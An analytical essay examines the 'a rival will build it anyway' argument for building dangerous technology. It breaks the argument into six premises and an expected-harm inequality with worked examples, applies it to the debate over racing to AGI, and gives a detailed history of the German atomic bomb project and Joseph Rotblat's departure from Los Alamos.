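# "A rival will build it anyway": the premises of the argument and how each can fail

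## The argument and the claims inside it

People who develop a dangerous technology often defend their work with the rival argument: a rival will build it anyway, so it is better that we build it first. Physicists used this argument in 1939 to urge the American government to take up uranium research, and officials used it ten years later to press for the hydrogen bomb. Today, American politicians and technology executives use it to explain why their country should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as it can.

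In that short form the argument sounds like a remark about a single fact, the rival's determination. It depends on a good deal more. A determined rival may be decades away from success, or no more dangerous with the technology than we would be, or at work only because we are. Written out in full, with "we" standing for whoever makes the argument, it has six premises:

1. Commitment premise: the rival is trying to build the technology and is able to. This is false if the rival has no programme, has given one up, or lacks the skill or materials to finish.
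2. Timing premise: if we abstain, the rival arrives at about the time we would have. This is false if our abstaining would put off the technology's arrival by long enough to matter.
3. Comparison premise: the rival's version, or its use of it, would do more harm than ours. This is false if the harm comes mostly from the technology itself, whoever holds it, or if we would use it just as badly.
4. Independence premise: our own work does not make the rival faster or more determined. This is false if the rival copies our results, or if it starts or hurries because it sees us at work.
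5. Leverage premise: being first lets us prevent or reduce the harm the rival would do. This is false if the rival gets its own version soon afterwards and can do as it likes with it.
6. No-agreement premise: the two sides cannot reach an agreement to abstain, or could not check that the other was keeping it. This is false if both would accept such an agreement and each could catch the other cheating.

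Conclusion: we should build the technology, and try to build it first.

People who use the argument seldom state the leverage and no-agreement premises. The short form also omits a connection between the timing and independence premises. The rival now has us to chase and our results to read, and both of those would change if we abstained. An estimate of its arrival date based on its present speed might therefore be too early.

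### Two appeals to a nuclear rival

The letter to President Roosevelt that began the American government's interest in atomic bombs contains only an undeveloped form of the argument. Three refugee physicists, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, had persuaded Albert Einstein to send it, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*. Most of the letter is about physics (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). Einstein now thought a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium almost certain, and a very powerful bomb conceivable, though "much less certain". He suggested that the government secure a supply of ore and find money to speed up the experiments.

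Einstein mentioned Germany only in the closing paragraph of his letter. He understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and he added that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating some of the American work. Both points are circumstantial evidence for the commitment premise, and Einstein left Roosevelt to infer that Germany was building a bomb, an attempt the German programme later gave up. The second point also counts against the independence premise, because the Germans were repeating American work. Einstein wrote nothing about timing, leverage or a possible agreement, and he hardly needed to spell out the comparison with Nazi Germany.

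Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the argument much more fully for the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, he sent the president a memorandum divided into numbered premises and conclusions. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) put the chance that such a weapon was feasible at better than even and judged that the Soviets were capable of building it. He thought a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He reasoned that the weapon might take about two years to perfect, so a Russian project begun some years earlier "may be well along to completion", but he offered no evidence that one had begun. His version of the comparison premise is unusually pure. He held that the danger lay in "human behavior" and not in the physical nature of the weapon, so what mattered was who would hold it.

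Two days earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had told the Secretary of Defense that sole Soviet possession would be "intolerable", and that American abstention "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Strauss wanted the United States to be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and the Chiefs hoped that possession might deter a war. The aims in both memoranda require the United States to have the bomb by the time the other side does, but not to get it first.

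Strauss considered only a one-sided American announcement, not an agreement, and he expected the Kremlin to disbelieve it. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) ordered the work to continue and said it would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy. That makes the no-agreement premise a claim about the present, which may need to be revised.

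Critics disputed the premises that Strauss had left out. Within a week of the announcement, the council of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warned that if Americans made hydrogen bombs the Russians would too, and that nobody should expect security from a monopoly. The first warning bears on independence, though it is ambiguous, since the Russians might have built theirs in any case. The second contradicts leverage. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents inside the government had also argued that the United States would have to forgo the weapon before it could persuade anyone else to.

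### The case for racing to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The rhetoric has remained competitive since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for measures that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

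The most careful reconstruction of the view comes from two of its opponents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that an actor "races" when its decisions about frontier AI (AI at or near the highest capability yet reached) serve mainly to get it to AGI before anyone else. They attribute four assumptions to people who want the United States to do this:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
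2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. The thought is that AGI would automate most labour, speed up research and the economy, and so turn into military superiority.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage. The usual fear is an authoritarian state that makes its rule worldwide and permanent.
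4. Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

Set against the six premises, the list has gaps.

| Premise | Nearest assumption | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 and 4 | Well: assumption 4 supplies the rival's intent, assumption 1 part of its ability |
| Timing | None | The word "race" implies it, but no assumption gives a date or a margin |
| Comparison | 3 | Partly: it concerns harm to the racing nation, not harm overall |
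| Independence | None | Missing |
| Leverage | 2 | More than covered: the premise needs some hold over the rival, not domination |
| No-agreement | None | Missing |

The view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine only partly matches the comparison premise because they deliberately treat it as a claim about national self-interest, which they regard as the less demanding version. A supporter who says that America *morally* ought to race must also show that an American victory would be much better for the world.

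Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aim much of their criticism at the two missing premises. They challenge independence by arguing that a country that races changes its opponent's incentives and may persuade it that restraint is hopeless, so the belief in a race could be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about China, which they say does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the no-agreement premise by pointing to Cold War cooperation between enemies and to proposals for verifying an AI agreement, though they decline to estimate how likely such an agreement is.

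A supporter could fairly complain that opponents drew up this list, and that some advocates do have a view about agreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series is among the best-known statements of the case, wanted the United States to negotiate an international safety regime once it was well ahead. So he accepts the no-agreement premise only until the United States has that lead, and expects the resulting leverage to make an agreement possible. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China will not attack before the lead is complete or refuse the terms it is later offered.

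Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use fewer premises. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well-informed actors that put their own survival first. The rationality premise explains why the rival would be committed at all, because a government that did not understand the stakes would have no reason to race. But it also weakens the argument, because a well-informed government would notice an American project and respond to it, perhaps with sabotage or an attack, which makes the independence premise look very hard to defend. Katzke and Futerman are also more exact about leverage. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, since rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to undermine the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

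Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the four assumptions from other arguments that supporters make. One is that AGI would cure diseases and raise growth, so sooner is better. That would be a reason to build it even without rivals, so the rival argument doesn't depend on it. Another is that researchers can only learn to make advanced AI safe by studying advanced AI, which, if true, reduces the downside of haste. The most relevant is the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow into a very large one, which would make the leverage premise easier to believe.

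### Measuring a lead

Debates about AI often include claims that one country is some number of months behind another. That number usually measures something other than how long the leader could safely wait, although people commonly read it that way.

Suppose a leading laboratory reached a certain level of capability in January 2025 and its follower reached that level in January 2026. The calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, is twelve months. Now suppose the leader stops all work in January 2026. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stay stopped before the follower drew level, and it may not be twelve months. The follower might catch up in five months by training its models on the outputs of the leader's models (a technique known as distillation). Or it might need twenty months if it had relied on help from the leader that ended when the leader stopped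 work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect the shorter figure in AI. If each gain takes more computing power and data than the last, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it. The follower can also use distillation. They doubt that AI companies can soon protect their models against theft by a well-equipped state, and a successful theft could cut catch-up time to almost nothing. But they acknowledge that better algorithms, which advanced AI might help discover, could let a leader pull away.

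The difference matters for any plan to use a lead. Aschenbrenner valued a healthy lead partly because the United States could "cash in" some of it by slowing down at the critical moment to work on safety. Catch-up time would limit how long it could slow down without losing the lead, so a government that relied on the calendar lag could slow down for far too long.

The remaining term, counterfactual effect, is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose we finish a weapon in 2030, and the rival would have finished one in 2032 if we had never started. The weapon exists by 2035 either way. Our work makes it arrive two years earlier, and also has whatever effects follow from our having it first. The timing premise amounts to the claim that the change in the arrival date is small.

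### States, companies and individual scientists

So far, "we" has stood for anyone. Whether the premises are true can depend on who "we" refers to, even if the technology and the year stay the same.

When a state makes the argument, the rival is another state. The leverage premise is most plausible in this case, because a government can use its armed forces and diplomats to turn a technical lead into influence. The no-agreement premise is also strongest here. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes restrain competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders.

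Within the United States, a legislature can bind every company at once, so the no-agreement premise is much weaker for two American laboratories worried about each other. The comparison premise also changes. OpenAI has opposed certain rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, on the ground that they would hurt America in its race with China. But if OpenAI alone stopped, the next to arrive might well be another American company. OpenAI would then have to defend a comparison between itself and, say, Google DeepMind, and the case against authoritarian government is irrelevant to that comparison. A company can answer that a law binding all American firms would hand the lead to China. That may be true, but the company is then making the state's argument, which depends on the state's premises.

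The premises apply differently to an individual scientist, such as an engineer who considers leaving an AI project that would replace her within a month. The timing premise is close to true for her, because the work would be finished at nearly the same date without her. This holds even if the whole project could delay the technology by years by shutting down. The leverage premise mostly fails, because she gains no influence over a foreign government by finishing a piece of work sooner than her replacement would. For the comparison premise, the person who would "build it anyway" is her replacement, and she would need some reason to think that person is more careless than she is.

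Some scientists are harder to replace. Szilard, Wigner and Teller were trying to get a government to begin, and an individual who succeeds at that may make the whole programme start sooner. Unlike the engineer, they could not have reasoned that the American work would go on at the same pace without them. In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein asked for money because, he explained, the experiments were limited to university budgets.

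## When the conclusion follows

The premises of the rival argument are matters of degree. A rival may be fairly likely or almost certain to build, its version may be slightly worse than ours or catastrophically worse, and a lead may prevent a little of the harm or nearly all of it. To see how these trade off, it helps to give each one a symbol:

- p is the chance that the rival builds the technology if we abstain.
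- q is the chance that the rival builds it if we build too.
- r is the expected harm of the rival's version, if there is one.
- w is the expected harm of our version, including anything that our having it provokes.
- k is the share of the rival's harm that our being first prevents.

Harm can be measured in any unit (deaths, money, the chance of a catastrophe), as long as r and w are in the same unit and cover the same people. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens may reach a different conclusion from one that counts harm to everybody.

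### The condition

If we abstain, only the rival can do harm, and it builds with probability p. The expected harm is p × r.

If we build, we cause harm w for certain. The rival still builds with probability q, but our lead removes a share k of the harm r the rival would do, leaving (1 − k) × r. The expected harm is w + q × (1 − k) × r.

Building is better only if the second total is smaller than the first. Rearranged, that gives:

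**w < r × [p − q × (1 − k)]**

The bracket is the fraction of r that we remove by building. In the formula, the commitment premise means that p is high, comparison sets r against w, independence means that q is no higher than p, and leverage means that k is high. The no-agreement premise also affects p, because a reliable agreement would make p small. Timing isn't in the formula yet.

Now suppose that being first prevents nothing (k = 0) and does not deter the rival (q is at least p). The bracket becomes p − q, which is zero or negative, and so is r times the bracket. The harm w can't be less than zero, so the condition is never met, and building never reduces harm, however bad the rival is. If q is higher than p, a worse rival strengthens the case for abstaining, because our work has made the worse outcome more likely. Strauss's claim that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in who held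 it was a claim about r, so it can't make the argument succeed when the bracket is zero or negative.

Grace (2026) makes a similar point with an analogy in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to finish before its enemies do, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' pulling is evidence about p, but it doesn't show whether a city would gain by pulling faster.

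The bracket also can't be larger than p. Even if being first prevented all of the rival's harm, w would have to be less than p × r for building to reduce the total harm. If the rival has a one in ten chance of building, its version must therefore be more than ten times as harmful as ours. If the two versions are equally harmful, building can't reduce the total.

People who make the argument often treat the rival as certain to build whatever we do, which means p = q = 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a country should race in that case, since they think no actor is certain to race. If the rival were certain to build, the condition would reduce to w < k × r. For example, if our version is half as harmful as the rival's, being first must prevent more than half of the rival's harm, and the claim that the rival will build anyway does not show that it would.

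Without any leverage, building can help only by persuading the rival to give up, so that q is well below p. The rival could decide that second place is not worth the money, or it might become alarmed and speed up, and general reasoning doesn't settle which. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. When one of them holds back a little, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. This result is about speed rather than whether anyone builds, but it is a reason not to assume the sign of p − q.

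Some advocates accept that the reaction may be hostile. The online essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* describes their position as a "race thesis", which holds that trying to build AI powerful enough for a decisive strategic advantage is America's best bet even if its rivals respond with their own project. The essay also mentions a pre-emptive Chinese strike as an extreme possibility. A rival project would raise q, and a strike would belong in w.

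### Two worked examples

Let p = 0.6, q = 0.8, r = 100 and w = 40. The rival is more likely than not to build, our building makes it somewhat more likely still, and its version is two and a half times as harmful as ours. Abstaining costs 60. The cost of building depends on how much our being first prevents:

| k | Cost of building | Compared with abstaining (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | Twice as bad |
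| 0.5 | 80 | Worse |
| 0.75 | 60 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 48 | Better |
| 1 | 40 | Better |

With these numbers, we should go first only if doing so prevents more than three quarters of the rival's harm. Someone who heard only that the rival would probably build, and that its version would be far worse, might well agree to go first without considering this condition. Whether a lead has ever prevented so large a share of a rival's harm is a historical question, and the American nuclear monopoly is the obvious test case.

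In other cases the conclusion follows by a wide margin. Let p = q = 0.9, r = 100, w = 20 and k = 0.9. The expected loss is 90 from abstaining and 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 29 from building. Building remains better until k falls to about 0.22, so even someone who doubted most of the leverage premise should build. The rival argument is not a fallacy, and a person who rejects it has to dispute some of the numbers.

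The forum writer niplav (2024) tried to fill in such numbers for AI in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, using a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws many random values for the uncertain inputs and looks at the spread of results. Racing came out better than not racing, which surprised niplav. But campaigning for an international project came out better than racing if the campaign had at least a 20% chance of success.

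That second result points to an option that the inequality leaves out, which is to seek an agreement and build only if the attempt fails. Take the first example with k = 0.9, where the loss from building is 48. Suppose that a failed attempt uses up enough of our lead to lower k to 0.75, which raises the loss from building to 60, and that a successful attempt means nobody builds. The attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 20%, since 0.8 × 60 = 48. (The match with niplav's figure is a coincidence.) So the no-agreement premise has to be stronger than the claim that an attempt would probably fail.

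### What a delay is worth

So far the formula treats a rival that would build the technology next month the same as one that would build it in five years. But if our abstaining delays the technology's first arrival and safety research continues in the meantime, the rival's version may be less dangerous. That would lower r in p × r without changing the harm from building it ourselves.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower developing advanced AI. It represents the danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the hazard at every later level of capability is proportional to e^(−S). At an illustrative rate, a year of research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by about 0.36.

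If r shrinks at that rate, a year's delay lowers the figure for abstaining in the first example from 60 to about 21. The figure for building was 48 at k = 0.9 and would be 40 even if being first prevented everything, so abstaining is now better at any value of k. A delay of less than three months would cancel building's advantage at k = 0.9. In the second example, building is still slightly better after a year, with abstaining down from 90 to about 32 and building at 29.

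Gan derived the 0.36 rate of learning from one group's judgement rather than measuring it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had judged that outside risk assessment and government caps might lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that drop as the effect of a twelve-month pause and solved for the rate that would produce it.

The factor of 0.36 also applies to the hazard rather than to the probability of catastrophe. Applying it to either gives nearly the same result when the probability is small, but not when it is large. At a probability of 75%, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, and 0.36 times that corresponds to a probability of about 39%, roughly half the original. If the harm in our example were a catastrophe of that likelihood, a year would reduce the expected harm from 60 to about 31 instead of 21. That is still less than the 40 that building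 causes at best.

There is a more serious difficulty. It is the rival that builds if we abstain, so the new safety knowledge has to reach the rival and the rival has to use it. Gan assumed that the follower learns at half the leader's rate, and at that rate a year's delay turns 60 only into about 36. Gan's simulations vary the pause and what happens afterwards:

| What the countries do | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if the follower's programme runs on |
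|---|---|---|
| Both go at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing to safety | 29% | 94% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and gives the computing to customers | 71% | 96% |

The leader is pausing here rather than abstaining, because it starts again. Even so, the right-hand column is evidence against the idea that delay alone will make a rival's technology safe. When the follower learns as fast as the leader, the 94% falls to 62%.

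The last row shows that much depends on how people use the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) likewise distinguishes a pause that gives all computing to customers from one that moves it into safety work. Delay can also do harm. In Gan's model, if safety research taught nobody anything, going slowly would only prolong the time that dangerous systems are in use.

Some advocates of racing think something close to this is true because researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that speed has a drawback even then. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next arrives. That seems right if how much they learn depends on how long they spend with each generation, though it doesn't establish how valuable a given month is.

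### Harms that can happen only once

The formula adds our harm to the rival's, which makes sense for two arsenals that could each kill different people but not for human extinction. In the first example, the total harm from building was 120 at k = 0. If 100 stands for the loss of everything, that total is higher than the maximum possible harm.

For harms of this kind, we should multiply the chances of survival instead of adding the harms. Here w = 40 means a 40% chance that our version destroys everything, and r = 100 means certain destruction if the rival's version arrives unhindered. At k = 0.5, we have a 0.6 probability of surviving each version. If the two dangers are independent, we survive both with probability 0.36, so the chance of disaster is 64%, where addition gave 80. The value of k at which building and abstaining are equally dangerous drops from 0.75 to about 0.58.

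So the correction favours the builder, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't change the main result. If being first prevents nothing and doesn't deter the rival, adding a second chance of disaster cannot lower the total risk.

In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all of them hoped to gain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar idea to two states that can each race or pause. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and allow the cost of losing control to exceed the value of winning. Above a certain cost, a self-interested state does best to pause even if the other keeps racing, because it would share in any disaster it helped to cause. The threshold is higher when the winner gets more of the prize. The preprint shows that this threshold exists under its assumptions, but does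 not establish whether governments are near it.

### Numbers that move together

Efforts to improve one of the five quantities tend to make another worse, so estimating them one at a time can be misleading.

Leverage is the clearest case. To prevent more of the rival's harm we may need a longer lead, and we may have to take less care to get it. In the first example, suppose that a careful programme would give k = 0.8 at w = 40, for a total of 56. A hurried programme gives k = 0.9 but raises w to 55, for a total of 63. Only the careful programme beats abstaining, although the hurried one has more leverage.

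A very high k may also require alarming methods. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes one response to the fear of a machine that would seize the world and destroy humanity: build another machine that seizes the world first without destroying humanity. That would bring k close to 1, but anything bad about a machine seizing the world would then have to be counted in w.

Averages can mislead for the same reason. The rivals most likely to build are often the ones whose harm our lead would do least to prevent. Suppose we think the rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong rival would certainly build, and our lead would prevent only half of its harm. A weak rival would build with probability 0.6, and our lead would prevent all of its harm. With the averages, q = 0.8 and k = 0.75, the expected harm from building is 60, the same as from abstaining. But the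 expected harm from building is 90 against the strong rival and 40 against the weak one, and the average of those is 65.

### Who does the estimating

The people with the best information about a technology are often the people who want to build it, and this can affect the conclusion even if they don't lie. In the first example with k = 0.65, the figure for building is 68 and abstaining is better. Someone who slants the estimates toward building, lowering w from 40 to 35 and raising k from 0.65 to 0.75, gets 55, which makes building better, and nobody could show that either change was unreasonable.

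The same pressure can distort the estimate of p. Grace observes that people who take the race for granted presume their rivals to be "immovably committed" to winning, then use this presumption to justify both going fast despite great harm to others and giving up on coordination. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on how harmful they believe losing control would be, whatever the actual harm. Opponents of the technology can bias the estimates in the other direction. A partial remedy is to calculate the value of each quantity at which the decision would reverse, as with k = 0.75 above, and then ask someone with no stake in the answer whether the true value is likely to be past that point.

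### Several likely premises at once

If the six premises are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. For the whole set to be more likely true than not, each premise would need to be just over 89% likely.

This is easy to miss because the short form of the argument mentions few of its premises. If a speaker defends only commitment, timing and comparison, and the audience finds each 80% likely, the three together have a probability of 51%. The argument also depends on the other three premises, which cut that figure in half.

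Real premises are not independent, so these products are only a guide. With six premises at 80%, the chance that all are true could be anything from zero to 80%. It is higher if they tend to be true together, but some premises make others less likely. A rival close enough behind to satisfy the timing premise will soon have its own version, which makes the leverage premise harder to satisfy. If each of those two is 70% likely, the chance that both are true is 49% when they are independent and could be as low as 40% when they conflict.

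A supporter can object that the premises don't all have to be fully true, and under the inequality this is correct. In the second worked example, k could drop from 0.9 to 0.3 and building would still do less harm, 83 against 90. Because one quantity can make up for a shortfall in another, multiplying the premises together can make the argument look weaker than it is. But if the bracket is zero or negative, no amount of harm from the rival can make up for it.

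## The German atomic bomb: a rival that had stopped trying

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb largely because its scientists feared that Germany was building one. In the inequality's terms, they thought p, the chance that the rival would build if the United States abstained, was high, and in 1939 they had good reasons to think so. By the summer of 1942 the commitment premise was false, but the Allies did not establish that until the end of 1944.

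### Why the fear was reasonable

In Berlin in December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann carried out the experiment that revealed nuclear fission. The following April, two pairs of scientists separately alerted the German authorities to fission's military uses, more than three months before Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. When war broke out in September, the German army took control of the research. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, point out that this was nearly three years before the Americans formed the Manhattan District to run their own project. They add that from 1939 to 1942 the Americans mostly saw themselves as catching up.

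Germany also had materials and talent. It held the Czechoslovak uranium mines, and in 1940 it captured a large stock of refined uranium in Belgium. The same year it seized the Norwegian plant that was Europe's only source of heavy water, which slows neutrons down so that ordinary uranium can sustain a chain reaction. It also had Werner Heisenberg, whose work many physicists in America respected.

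All this was evidence that Germany was interested in a bomb and might be able to make one, but not that anyone had decided to. There were also reasons to doubt that Germany would succeed. The Nazis had driven many physicists out of the country. Two Göttingen scientists had raised one of the first alarms, but the authorities soon drafted them into other military research. Still, a high value of p was the reasonable estimate for someone in Washington in 1941.

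### What Germany decided in 1942

The army's physicists had concluded in 1939 that a bomb was possible in principle but, as Heisenberg recalled, at least five years away. By the end of 1941, German military and scientific leaders could see that a bomb would not help them win the war in the near term. The army handed the work to a civilian research council during 1942. In June the physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to the introduction to the German Historical Institute's *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall*, they told him that with their existing resources they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb, and the government then abandoned the idea.

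Reactor research continued until 1945, at institutes whose directors set their own priorities and competed for supplies. But Speer had lost interest in a weapon. He later wrote that a bomb would have taken all of Germany's productive capacity and would not have been ready before 1947. In the summer of 1943 he released about 1,200 tons of uranium for ammunition.

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, three months after the meeting with Speer. The Americans therefore did most of their work and spent most of their money after their rival had given up. The German effort peaked that year at about seventy scientists, roughly forty of whom spent more than half their time on fission. The Manhattan Project employed about 120,000 people at its peak, mostly in construction and plant operation. It cost about $2 billion, while the German project had a budget of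 8 million reichsmarks, or about $2 million.

### What the Allies knew, and when

Outsiders could not easily tell that Germany had given up on building a bomb. A reactor can produce plutonium, which is a bomb material, so a country that wants only a reactor does much of the same early work as one that wants a bomb.

The Allies were also slow to organise a search. In September 1943 the American army's chief of staff was told that nobody was properly coordinating intelligence on foreign nuclear work. Groves responded by creating the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists to follow the advancing armies. His officers in London interviewed refugee scientists and read German physics journals. They also estimated the output of the Czechoslovak mines from the size of the waste heaps in aerial photographs.

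The first Alsos team learned little about nuclear matters in southern Italy. Before the Normandy landings, Groves was worried enough to warn General Eisenhower that the Germans might use radioactive poisons on the beaches. After Rome fell in June 1944, interviews with Italian physicists suggested that the German effort was not far advanced, but this was not enough to rule out a bomb.

The decisive evidence came from Strasbourg, which the Alsos team entered in late November 1944. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, had fled and left papers in his office. From these and other documents, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, learned that the Germans had no practical way to enrich uranium and had never reached production. He concluded that they had no bomb and were unlikely to have one "in any reasonable time".

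Some officials remained unsure. In December a German offensive in the Ardennes surprised the Allies, which cast doubt on other intelligence, including Goudsmit's. Alsos sent a team to check that an unusually destructive rocket explosion near Antwerp had not been nuclear. In March 1945, almost three years after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb, Groves wrote only that the Strasbourg papers tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us".

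In April an Alsos team reached Haigerloch, a village in southwestern Germany, and found Heisenberg's last experimental reactor in a cellar. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction. The Germans had buried its uranium and heavy water nearby.

### Unwilling or unable?

The decisions of 1942 show that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. Whether it could have built one still matters, because if it could, it might have resumed the effort.

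Heisenberg claimed in 1947 that his last reactor had needed only a little more uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Park and colleagues tested this with a computer model based on surviving uranium cubes and wartime records. They calculated the ratio of neutrons in each generation of fissions to neutrons in the one before. A chain reaction sustains itself when this ratio reaches 1, and the model gave 0.94 for Heisenberg's reactor. Closing that gap would have taken about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water in the reactor, more of each than Germany had. The Americans used graphite instead of heavy water, but German graphite contained too much boron to work. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a working reactor of either kind during the war.

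The calculation concerns the materials Germany actually had, but a government that badly wanted a bomb might have invested in purer graphite and more heavy water. Allied attacks also reduced the supply, and Norwegian commandos sank 679 kg of heavy water in 1944. But even the plant's entire wartime output, about 2,840 kg, was less than the model's minimum workable amount of roughly 3,300 kg. The calculation also leaves out uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, for which the Strasbourg papers are the better evidence.

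The scientists gave conflicting explanations. From July 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. On 6 August they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. At first Heisenberg refused to believe it, and Hahn said he had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. In the *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, Heisenberg says that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Kurt Diebner, who had managed much of the army's research, blamed officials who wanted immediate results.

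Weizsäcker offered a more flattering explanation, that the physicists had not wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Later in the conversation Weizsäcker said they had all been convinced the work could not be finished during the war. He then suggested that they might have had a bomb by the winter of 1944–45 if they had started earlier. Soon afterwards he suggested that they would have failed even with an effort as large as the American one, because the Allies would have bombed the factories. None of these statements is strong evidence on its own.

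The journalist Thomas Powers defended a version of the view that the scientists deliberately held back in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), but the historian Mark Walker and most other specialists reject it. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited the Farm Hall transcripts, found that the scientists had not seriously worked on the details of a bomb and had judged it too big and too expensive for wartime Germany. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg admitted that he had never properly calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and his first attempt to explain the calculation contained serious errors.

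On either account, Germany was not trying to build a bomb after 1942, but the accounts differ over how safe the Allies were. If Powers is right, Germany may have been able to build one, and the Allies' safety depended on a few scientists continuing to hold back. The evidence favours Walker's view that the obstacles were industrial and that a decision in Berlin to build a bomb would not quickly have removed them.

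The recordings also bear on the independence premise. Hahn said that material his American colleagues sent him until 1940 had shown him they were interested in fission, and Weizsäcker had heard that year of isotope work at General Electric. Knowing this did not make Germany race. Part of the reason may be that American secrecy hid the later, much larger effort. But the German physicists, whom the Americans overestimated, also assumed that nobody else could do in wartime what they could not. One of them recalled that at their first wartime meeting they had thought a negative result would be valuable, because it would mean that the enemy could not have a bomb either.

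### What the discovery changed

The Manhattan Project continued after the Strasbourg findings and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then its focus had shifted from Germany to Japan and the Soviet Union.

Japan was an enemy but hardly a rival in building a bomb. Groves's intelligence staff thought it had too little uranium ore and industry, and too few qualified physicists, to get far. The argument for using the bomb against Japan was that it might end the war sooner, which was not the argument that had started the project. The Soviet Union was a possible future rival, so the original argument could be made again about it. In March 1945 Groves arranged for more than 600 bombers to destroy a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because Soviet troops were about to reach it.

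One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave because of Germany, at least by his own account. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, with the British team. He first explained his decision publicly in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In a passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he says he started the work because he had convinced himself that only an Allied bomb could stop the Germans from using theirs. He never meant the Allies to use it, even against Germany. His version of the argument therefore depended entirely on there being a German bomb to deter.

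In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said he had felt from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In the extract published as *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If he remembered this correctly, the purpose had begun to shift months before Strasbourg. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

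Rotblat wondered why others whose main motive had been Germany did not do the same. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

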